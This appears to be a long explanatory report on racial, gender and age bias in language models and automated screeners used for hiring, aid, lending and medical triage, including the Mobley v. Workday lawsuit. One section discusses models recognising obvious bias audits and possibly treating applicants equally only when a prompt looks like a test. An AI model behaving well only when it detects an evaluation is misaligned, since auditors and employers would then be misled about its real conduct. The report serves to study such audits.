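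In a parallel test with names drawn mainly from US records, three of the four models showed no significant gaps between ethnic groups. The fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29 significant gaps. It gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

The wording of a job advertisement can also change how a model treats applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose sex or race was stated in the prompt. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" in the advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" had a larger effect, lowering the scores of candidates who were not white. Gao and colleagues left out the text of the advertisements, so their test could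 not have detected either effect.

These results are harder to interpret than a résumé rejection. A model that recommends jobs might reasonably infer that a company asking new staff to "mirror our long-standing enterprise culture" would be a poor place for a Black applicant to work, but the applicant would still hear about fewer jobs. The findings also do not contradict the preference for Black names in Gao's audit, because the prompts used labels instead of names.

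### Did developers overcorrect?

The usual explanation for the change of direction is overcorrection. Swapping names is the easiest way to test a hiring model and the easiest test to turn into a news story, so developers have a strong reason to train the bias away. If training rewards a model for being generous to minority applicants, through human ratings or sample answers, it could push the model past equal treatment. Törnberg's results fit this account, since the models he tested favoured Black names on hireability, the most obvious thing to test, but not on self-discipline.

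The timing also fits, but imperfectly. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, and GPT-3.5-turbo still favoured white names, so post-training alone does not reverse the preference. Commercial developers would have to have changed something about their post-training between 2023 and 2024, and outsiders do not know what they changed.

Models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of a common mechanism. But the correlation between the two gaps is only about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, then, how strongly a model favours Black names has almost no relation to how strongly it favours women. If developers did overcorrect, they seem to have done so separately for race and for sex, or by very different amounts.

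Pretraining text also changed between model generations. It may now include more discussion of biased hiring programs, and even of these experiments. Gao and colleagues took the names they tested from the published lists of the two best-known studies of employers. A model trained on hundreds of articles about Lakisha and Jamal could have learned to associate those names with unfair rejection, and might be more likely to favor those applicants without any instruction from its developer. This is speculation, but none of these audits rules it out.

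Testing the explanation requires comparing the same model before and after post-training. The comparison by Wang, Shen and Thaler comes closest, and it partly supports the explanation, since post-training increased the preference for women and Black candidates. But the pretrained versions already slightly preferred both groups, so there was no bias against either to overcorrect. A model may also respond differently to a name than to a stated race or sex. None of these studies shows that post-training reversed a preference for white names. A better test would run Gao's 24,024 pairs on saved copies of an open model from each stage of training.

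### Who loses, and what would help

A preference for Black names is still discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whichever group benefits. If an employer used Llama 3.1 8B as Gao and colleagues did, 10,000 white applicants would receive about 300 fewer callbacks than 10,000 Black applicants with identical profiles. This would be disparate treatment, and the gap is larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, who favored white applicants.

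If the developer's later training produced the bias, however, it is not propagation. Someone who believes that models discriminate because they absorb society's prejudice would have predicted the result for GPT-3.5-turbo but been wrong about the direction of the bias in most later models. The claim that training data carry social bias into decisions now has much weaker support for names on résumés than for stereotypes in stories or judgements of dialect.

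Removing racist pages from the training text would do little to change a preference that comes from human ratings. A developer might remove that preference by changing the ratings instead. Deleting names before a model reads the applications would prevent the kind of discrimination Gao and colleagues measured, but it would leave in the descriptions that changed the salary estimates in Keita's experiment.

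## Five models and the question of what an audit measures

Audits of language models contradict each other, and the reversal between model generations explains only part of the disagreement. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found that models penalised them, and two found both. In one of the mixed audits, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model favoured women when choosing from a set of candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when assessing one candidate at a time. Newer results also conflict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that four of five models scored Japanese résumés significantly higher under women's names, while a larger test in September 2026 found almost no differences between groups.

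### Rating and ranking requests for aid

Lukk suspected that the form of the question caused much of the conflict. To test this, Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns, and added names that suggested a sex and one of four ethnic groups. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

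When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants on average, equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, a gap that could be due to chance, and Black claimants showed no gap. Asian claimants were therefore the only group for whom the direction of the effect clearly changed with the format. All these effects are small. The cause of the hardship mattered far more. People in trouble through no fault of their own received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused their trouble.

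Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In the visible version, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount. In the disguised version, the names came with different stories, balanced so that no group had better stories overall. The average racial gap was $36 in the visible version and $121 in the disguised one. Some of that increase may be noise, because the figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favours. Random variation in the payments therefore raises the average, and a model that splits the money equally has no such variation.

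### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 invented applications each for jobs, consumer credit and emergency care from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibaltu and colleagues, 2026), a public test set, and submitted each under all 40 names that Lukk had used. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions on interviews, loans or urgent care, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Including follow-up experiments, the study took 40,726 requests.

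Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose one main test, so they could not later pick whichever comparison looked most striking. The test was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. The two formats differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They found no sign of a reversal, but the interval is too wide to exclude one as small as Lukk's.

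They had also planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men, in each combination of three fields and three formats. None of the gaps was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Black applicants may well have a slight advantage in ratings. Their ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half of Lukk's figure, and either result would have counted as significant if tested alone. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. For these applications, that rules out anything close to the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers.

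Applications also ranked higher when they were listed first in a set, by 0.11 places or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest gap between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that being listed first mattered about as much as any group effect.

Position effects are much stronger in other tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models picked the better of two summaries. When the researchers swapped the order, the models chose the same position again, and therefore the other summary, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could easily mistake a position effect like this for racial bias.

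### When finding no gap is informative

An audit can find no gap because there isn't one or because the test is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to distinguish these two explanations by planting gaps of known size in the triage rankings and checking whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 at 0.08, but with an interval that included zero. The method therefore works for large gaps but is unreliable at the size in dispute.

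Vohra and Ravikiran's better evidence is an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary test checks only whether they rule out a gap of zero. The researcher has to set the size that matters beforehand. They used Lukk's results of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings as their limits. The first hiring rankings were too imprecise to pass, so they collected 600 more sets of four. The combined estimate for Black applicants was +0.008 places, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 places in either direction. That is below the 0.067 limit, so the result is good evidence that the models had no ranking bias that large, although the researchers decided to collect the extra data only after seeing the first results.

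They did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times the limit, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could exist in both fields undetected. The ratings were precise enough to rule out Lukk's figure in all three fields.

The hiring result is also a weaker answer to Lukk than it looks. Lukk found a ranking penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants, but Vohra and Ravikiran report the extended hiring data only for Black and white applicants. For Asian job applicants, the interval for the difference between formats runs from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, so a reversal remains possible.

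Allowing ties may also have mattered, since a model that must rank identical applications will produce a difference even if it has no preference. When the researchers reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. They could not tell whether the subject of charity or the way Lukk had written the appeals was responsible.

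### When a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran built four kinds of set to find out how the models treated an obvious audit. In a fresh session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, once as an open question and once as multiple choice.

| The four applications in a set | Sets in which all four tied | Called a bias test, open question | Called a bias test, multiple choice |
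|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different ethnic groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different, with names from different ethnic groups | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different, with names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

Whether a model recognizes a bias test matters because post-training may teach it to treat people equally whenever a prompt looks like one. An employer would then learn little from a perfect score, because real applications don't arrive as four copies of one résumé. For this reason, all of the study's evidence on ranking comes from the disguised sets. The multiple-choice question used to measure recognition seems to have suggested the answer, since the models chose "bias test" for about three-quarters of the sets in the table's last row, which contained no ethnic comparison.

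Lukk thought equal splitting might mean that the models had detected the audit. Other possibilities were that they were repeating answers learned from similar tests, or that equal shares are correct when only the names differ. In support of the first two, Lukk notes that the models rarely split the money equally when appeals differed only in the cause of hardship. But the cause of hardship is arguably relevant to who deserves aid, unlike a name. A hobby is a better comparison because it is also irrelevant, and the models tied applications that differed only in a hobby every time.

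Every set of identical applications was also easy to recognise as a test, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether the models tied the applications because they recognised a test or because the applications were equally good. Separating these explanations would require identical applications that models don't recognise as a test, or varied ones that they do.

Two other experiments show that a test can mislead when its purpose is obvious. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) reworded prompts for six open models to make it clearer that gender was the subject. The models then used "they" more and "he" less, and small changes to prompts from earlier studies often altered or reversed the measured bias. However, some of the prompts asked outright for a "gendered pronoun", so the models may have been answering a different question rather than detecting a test.

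In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with bare hiring prompts, on which models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed little bias. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, the reverse of the old prejudice against them. Vohra and Ravikiran also used bare prompts, so their results don't show whether their five models would stay even-handed with more context.

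### Associations that explicit tests miss

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that the usual tests miss bias because they ask about it too directly. GPT-4 did very well on such tests. When a question invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave eight models a word test adapted from psychology. The model receives a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices, for example, and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is:

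bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

If Julia gets five of seven wedding words and two of seven office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. The score is 1 if the words split completely along stereotyped lines and 0 if there is no pattern. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one case GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

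Bai and colleagues also had models make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial job. The bias was smaller when it considered one person at a time, which supports Lukk's broader point that the format matters. GPT-4's word scores also predicted its decisions, but it completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced the second.

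The best reply is that a model can learn a stereotype without applying it in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class. Seven linked the upper-class surnames to elite schools and universities significantly more than they did common surnames. The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under different surnames. For five models, an equivalence test showed that the surname changed the score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but the surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surnames' effect on decisions was 0.20, though with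 so few models the true figure could be much higher or negative.

Part of what the word test detects may not be racial prejudice either. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Bai, found that the post-trained version of Llama 3 linked "black" to negative words, guilt and weapons in 91.4% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%, a lean in the opposite direction. Inside the model, "black" and "white" were represented mainly as colours. The version without post-training scored 64.1%, however, so post-training had still made the association worse.

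People also produce extreme scores on this test. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026), 40 Dutch speakers matched street slang and standard Dutch words to names. In 100 of 160 attempts, they gave every slang word to the name that suggested a migrant background. The researchers think the participants spotted the two categories and sorted the words accordingly, which shows knowledge of the stereotype rather than an automatic attitude.

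These replies do not refute Bai's decision test. Abdullah X's models scored the same profile under different surnames, whereas Bai and colleagues found the most bias when models chose between two people. Vohra and Ravikiran had models compare applicants and found no clear effect, but their applications contained qualifications, while Bai's candidates had only short profiles that the model had made up. A stereotype may matter most when a model has little other information, for instance when a manager asks a chatbot which of two colleagues should run the budget meeting.

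Models that reason in writing before they answer may be less prone to this. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test. Switching reasoning on cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18 but made almost no difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

### What a sound audit needs

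An auditor should put the question in the form the employer will use, and preferably in several forms. Finding no gap in yes-or-no decisions doesn't rule out a gap in rankings or salaries. In Keita and colleagues' audit, for example, the male versions of résumés received higher salary estimates, but the jobs recommended for men tilted only slightly towards management. The applications should differ in quality as real ones do, the prompt should include the employer's instructions, and each group should appear equally often in each place on the list. If the auditor finds no gap, the report should state how large a gap the test could have missed.

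The auditor also has to check that the groups received equal applications. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly missed this. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. Once they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points.

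Even a careful name test measures only the effect of names, not the penalty for dialect. Removing names can also leave other signs of a person's background. Karvonen and Marks found that models inferred race from membership of a college's alumni network. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models ranked anonymised résumés that contained only subtle cultural markers. They generally placed résumés suggesting Chinese or white candidates above those suggesting Indian or Malay candidates.

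None of these researchers tested a product that an employer was using. A commercial screening system may combine a language model with other software and the employer's criteria. To find out whether such a system discriminates, an outsider would need records of who applied and who was turned down.

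## Mobley v. Workday: a lawsuit over automated rejection

Workday sells software that employers use to advertise jobs, collect applications and, if they choose, rate applicants with AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, job applicants allege that these ratings discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has found that its software discriminates. The applicants have been trying since 2025 to get the screening system's records.

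### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the suit in February 2023. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted some of his examples in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). While working on contract at Hewlett Packard, Mobley applied there for a job whose requirements, he says, mirrored those of his current one. The company rejected him the next month. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

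A rejection at that time of night suggests that software sent it, but doesn't show what rule the software followed. For instance, an employer could have set the system to reject everyone without a certain licence.

The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to a Reuters report that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relayed in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. If the chance of an offer is 3% each time, perhaps because the jobs are popular, this rises to about 1 in 21. Among millions of applicants, some will have a record like Mobley's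 without any discrimination.

Lin only had to decide whether the claim was plausible. She relied on the number and timing of the rejections and on Mobley's allegation that the software had learned from biased data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Why a software vendor can be liable

Workday first argued that it is a software company, not Mobley's employer or an employment agency. Judge Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that the law covered Workday. After he amended the complaint, she let part of the case go ahead that July.

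Lin relied on the federal laws against job discrimination, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a task they traditionally do themselves to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program then does the work. She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, which left his disparate impact claims.

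Lin tested the theory on a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy it don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the vendor could not be held liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview the older ones. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable because it has no part in that decision.

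Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process."

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a joint lawsuit that each member has to choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and were not recommended after its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was not a reason to withhold notice.

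She applied the low standard of proof that courts use at that stage. A Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the ruling was preliminary and relied on "allegations, not evidence."

Further rulings went mostly against Workday. In July 2025 Lin expanded the case to include applicants whom employers had rated with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024. In March 2026 she rejected an argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants, as HR Dive reported. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters was enough for these claims to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that the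 tools screen out people whose work history suggests illness, such as those who have taken medical leave. But she threw out another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission. Workday told HR Dive that the claims in the suit were false. In July 2026 Lin refused to let the company appeal the age-law question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

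None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. They settled what the applicants may try to prove.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever rated the great majority of the collective's members. It argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

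The comparison of employers is the most interesting of these arguments, because if the feature hurts applicants, they should do worse at employers that have it on. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will report rejections from almost every employer. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on.

### What the disputed tools do

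The class dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with a job posting. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch searches past applicants for people a recruiter might want to contact. Workday says two companies built these tools and trained them on different data.

The first is the best documented. Workday's *Candidate Skills Match* (2023), a guide for administrators, explains that the program extracts skills from the application and the job posting and rates the overlap as strong, good, fair or low. Required skills count for more. The program ignores how long applicants have used a skill, how recently they acquired it and how many years they have worked. A bookkeeper with thirty years' experience therefore gets no more credit than one with a single year, which could hurt older applicants. But a skill last used in 1998 counts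 in full, which could help them. The description alone doesn't show which effect is larger. An applicant can also get a "low" for reasons unrelated to ability, such as submitting a résumé in a language other than English.

Workday's guide describes the method as machine learning and does not mention a language model. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, years before employers could buy chatbots. One of the tools may contain a language model, but neither the court's orders nor Workday's guide establishes this. The case is therefore evidence about automated screening in general, and about how courts might treat a language model that does the same job.

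The plaintiffs allege that the bias comes from training Workday's AI on information about employers' existing staff, so a company with a mostly young, white workforce would get recommendations for more young, white people. Mobley also alleges that one tool learns which candidates an employer dislikes and recommends fewer like them. If so, the software would be repeating a particular employer's habits, and filtering hateful pages out of a collection of web text would not stop it.

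Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools are not trained to use, or even identify, race, age or disability. That would be a good defense against a charge of disparate treatment but a weaker one against disparate impact, because a program that never receives an applicant's race can still give weight to a college, a gap in employment or a way of describing skills that is more common in one group.

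### How disparate impact would be proved

The applicants have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. The usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through. Here is an invented employer that uses a screener:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,500 | 1,000 |
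| Advanced to interview | 600 | 300 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |

Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 30 / 40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this screener fails the test.

The rule doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the employer had advanced four of ten white applicants and three of ten Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but one different decision would erase the gap. So courts also look at statistical significance. With 2,500 applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points is about five times the standard error, which makes chance a very poor explanation.

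Employers can also discriminate and still satisfy the four-fifths rule. In Kline and colleagues' study, large employers contacted applicants with Black names at 0.92 times the rate of applicants with white names, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8. The ratio in Bertrand and Mullainathan's older study was 0.67, which is below it.

The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnicity but not age, so the 15,000 people in the age collective would have to rely on other statistics. Employers also have an easier defence under the age law, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not that the practice was a business necessity.

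A paired audit would not settle any of this. If the screener in the example advances everyone who lists at least six of the ten skills in the job posting, swapping the names on all 2,500 applications will not change any result, but the selection rates will still be 40% and 30%. The legality of that difference depends on whether the six skills matter for the job and whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory test. If an audit did find that names changed the results, the applicants would still have to show that real employers had turned the tool on and that it affected who advanced.

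The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting the data they need. When Mobley asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's bias-evaluation data, the company replied that "no such data exists," and Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge at the same court as Lin, accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A year later she ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for those records.

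Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, which is missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. That would be imprecise, because some people graduate late and some older applicants leave the year off.

Workday's *Demystifying AI in Hiring* states that "there's no evidence that the technology results in harm to protected groups." That may be true, but outsiders have little reason to trust the claim while they can't see the tests. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) says it is unclear whether the algorithms produced measurable disparities, and whether human oversight reduced or worsened them.

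### A private lawsuit without federal support

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the law can apply to Workday. But on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC later closed its disparate impact charges, and the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

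These steps do not bind private plaintiffs, so *Mobley* continues, but they leave applicants to pay for statisticians and legal disputes over data themselves. Lin has already dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so if the Supreme Court abolished disparate-impact liability under the federal statutes, the plaintiffs would have to rely on their California claims.

### One screener for many employers

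More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, reportedly including two-thirds of the Fortune 500. At that scale, a bias in a shared screening program could become systemic discrimination. Someone rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply to another firm, but that doesn't help if a biased program rejected them and the other firm uses it too.

Suppose ten employers each use a screener that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from group A and 30% from group B. In one case, the ten screeners make their mistakes independently. In the other, the employers all use the same screener, so each applicant gets the same result at all ten.

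| | Ten independent screeners | One shared screener |
|---|---|---|
| Average rejections per person, group A | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average rejections per person, group B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Rejected by all ten, per 100,000 in group A | 0.01 | 20,000 |
| Rejected by all ten, per 100,000 in group B | 0.6 | 30,000 |

The independent figures come from multiplying the chances of rejection. For example, 0.2 to the tenth power is about one in ten million. An auditor who examined any single employer would find the same gap of 10 percentage points in both cases. But almost every qualified person gets an interview somewhere when the screeners are independent, while a shared screener shuts the same 30% of group B out of every employer.

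Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed a measure of this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022):

homogenization = (share of people whom everyone rejects) / (product of the separate rejection rates)

If two employers each reject 20% of people and their mistakes are independent, both will reject 4%. If they share a screener, both will reject the same 20%, so the measure is 20 / 4 = 5. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, models that shared training data reliably produced more uniform outcomes than independent mistakes would. Building different systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Two employers who buy products based on the same language model therefore won't necessarily reject the same people.

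In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared hiring algorithm can do harm even without bias against any group. They modelled two firms that hire in turn from the same pool, each using either its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse hires than if both had used their recruiters. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter might have made a different mistake. The result shows that this is mathematically possible under certain conditions, not that it happens at actual companies.

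The example with ten employers exaggerates the difference. Human employers often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent. Workday's customers each decide which features to switch on and how to configure them, so they don't fully share one screener. Still, Kline and colleagues found that discrimination was concentrated in a minority of firms, which left Black applicants with many employers who treated them about equally. A biased screener in wide use could remove that alternative.

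But correcting one shared program is easier than retraining ten thousand managers, and if the vendor is liable, one successful lawsuit could force the correction. Lin's ruling on agents may therefore matter more in the long run than whether Mobley should have been hired.

### Whether recruiters correct the software

Workday's defence depends heavily on how recruiters use its ratings. Recruiters who examine the applications themselves may catch the program's mistakes, but if they just follow its advice, any bias in the ratings will carry over into their decisions.

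Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, over 1,526 rounds in total. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, then picked three candidates. Two résumés were from white men, two from equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and one from a weaker candidate. Names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union indicated race. Some participants had no help, while others saw recommendations that the researchers had made neutral or biased towards one group.

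Participants who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and minority candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, whether white or minority, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases, so they were not just using the recommendations as an excuse for their own prejudice. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job.

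The design made the advice easy to follow. Four of the five candidates were equally good, so participants could accept a biased recommendation without choosing a weaker one. A recruiter might resist more if the program recommended someone plainly worse. The participants were also online volunteers who would never have to work with the people they picked. But employers buy screening software to handle large numbers of similar applications, so the near-ties in the experiment are plausible.

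Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the program. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), Andi Peng and colleagues had people read short biographies and use different programs to help them pick out those who worked in a given occupation. More accurate programs improved people's choices, but some programs reduced gender bias in the final decisions and others increased it. Bad advice from a program can also affect people's later decisions. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute gave volunteers systematically wrong advice in a simulated medical task, and the volunteers kept making the same errors after the advice stopped.

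Overreliance explains some of this, but perhaps not all. Wilson and colleagues found that biased recommendations could sway even participants who rated them as poor or unimportant. Warning recruiters that a program may be biased might therefore help less than hiding its rating until they have read the application. Employers could check how much their recruiters defer to the software by counting how often those recruiters interview applicants it rated "low".

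## Medical advice: unequal treatment and misused answers

In medicine, a model can treat people unequally, and people can also misuse its answers, because patients often question the model themselves, whereas job applicants rarely see what a screening program wrote about them. OpenAI reported within weeks of launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026 that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

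### One emergency, 32 patients

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. They presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgently to treat the patient, which tests to run, what treatment to give and whether to assess mental health. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients.

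Models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. This held for all nine models and after correction for the number of comparisons.

Omar and colleagues also compared the models' recommendations with physicians' judgement of what each case needed. In the best-known result from that comparison, the models recommended a mental-health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). *AI health literacy* gives the same figure as a comparison with other groups of patients, which is a different claim, because a model could refer one group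 more often than another and still refer both too rarely. The multiple is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since seven times as many referrals means seven patients in 100 if physicians would refer one, but 70 if they would refer ten.

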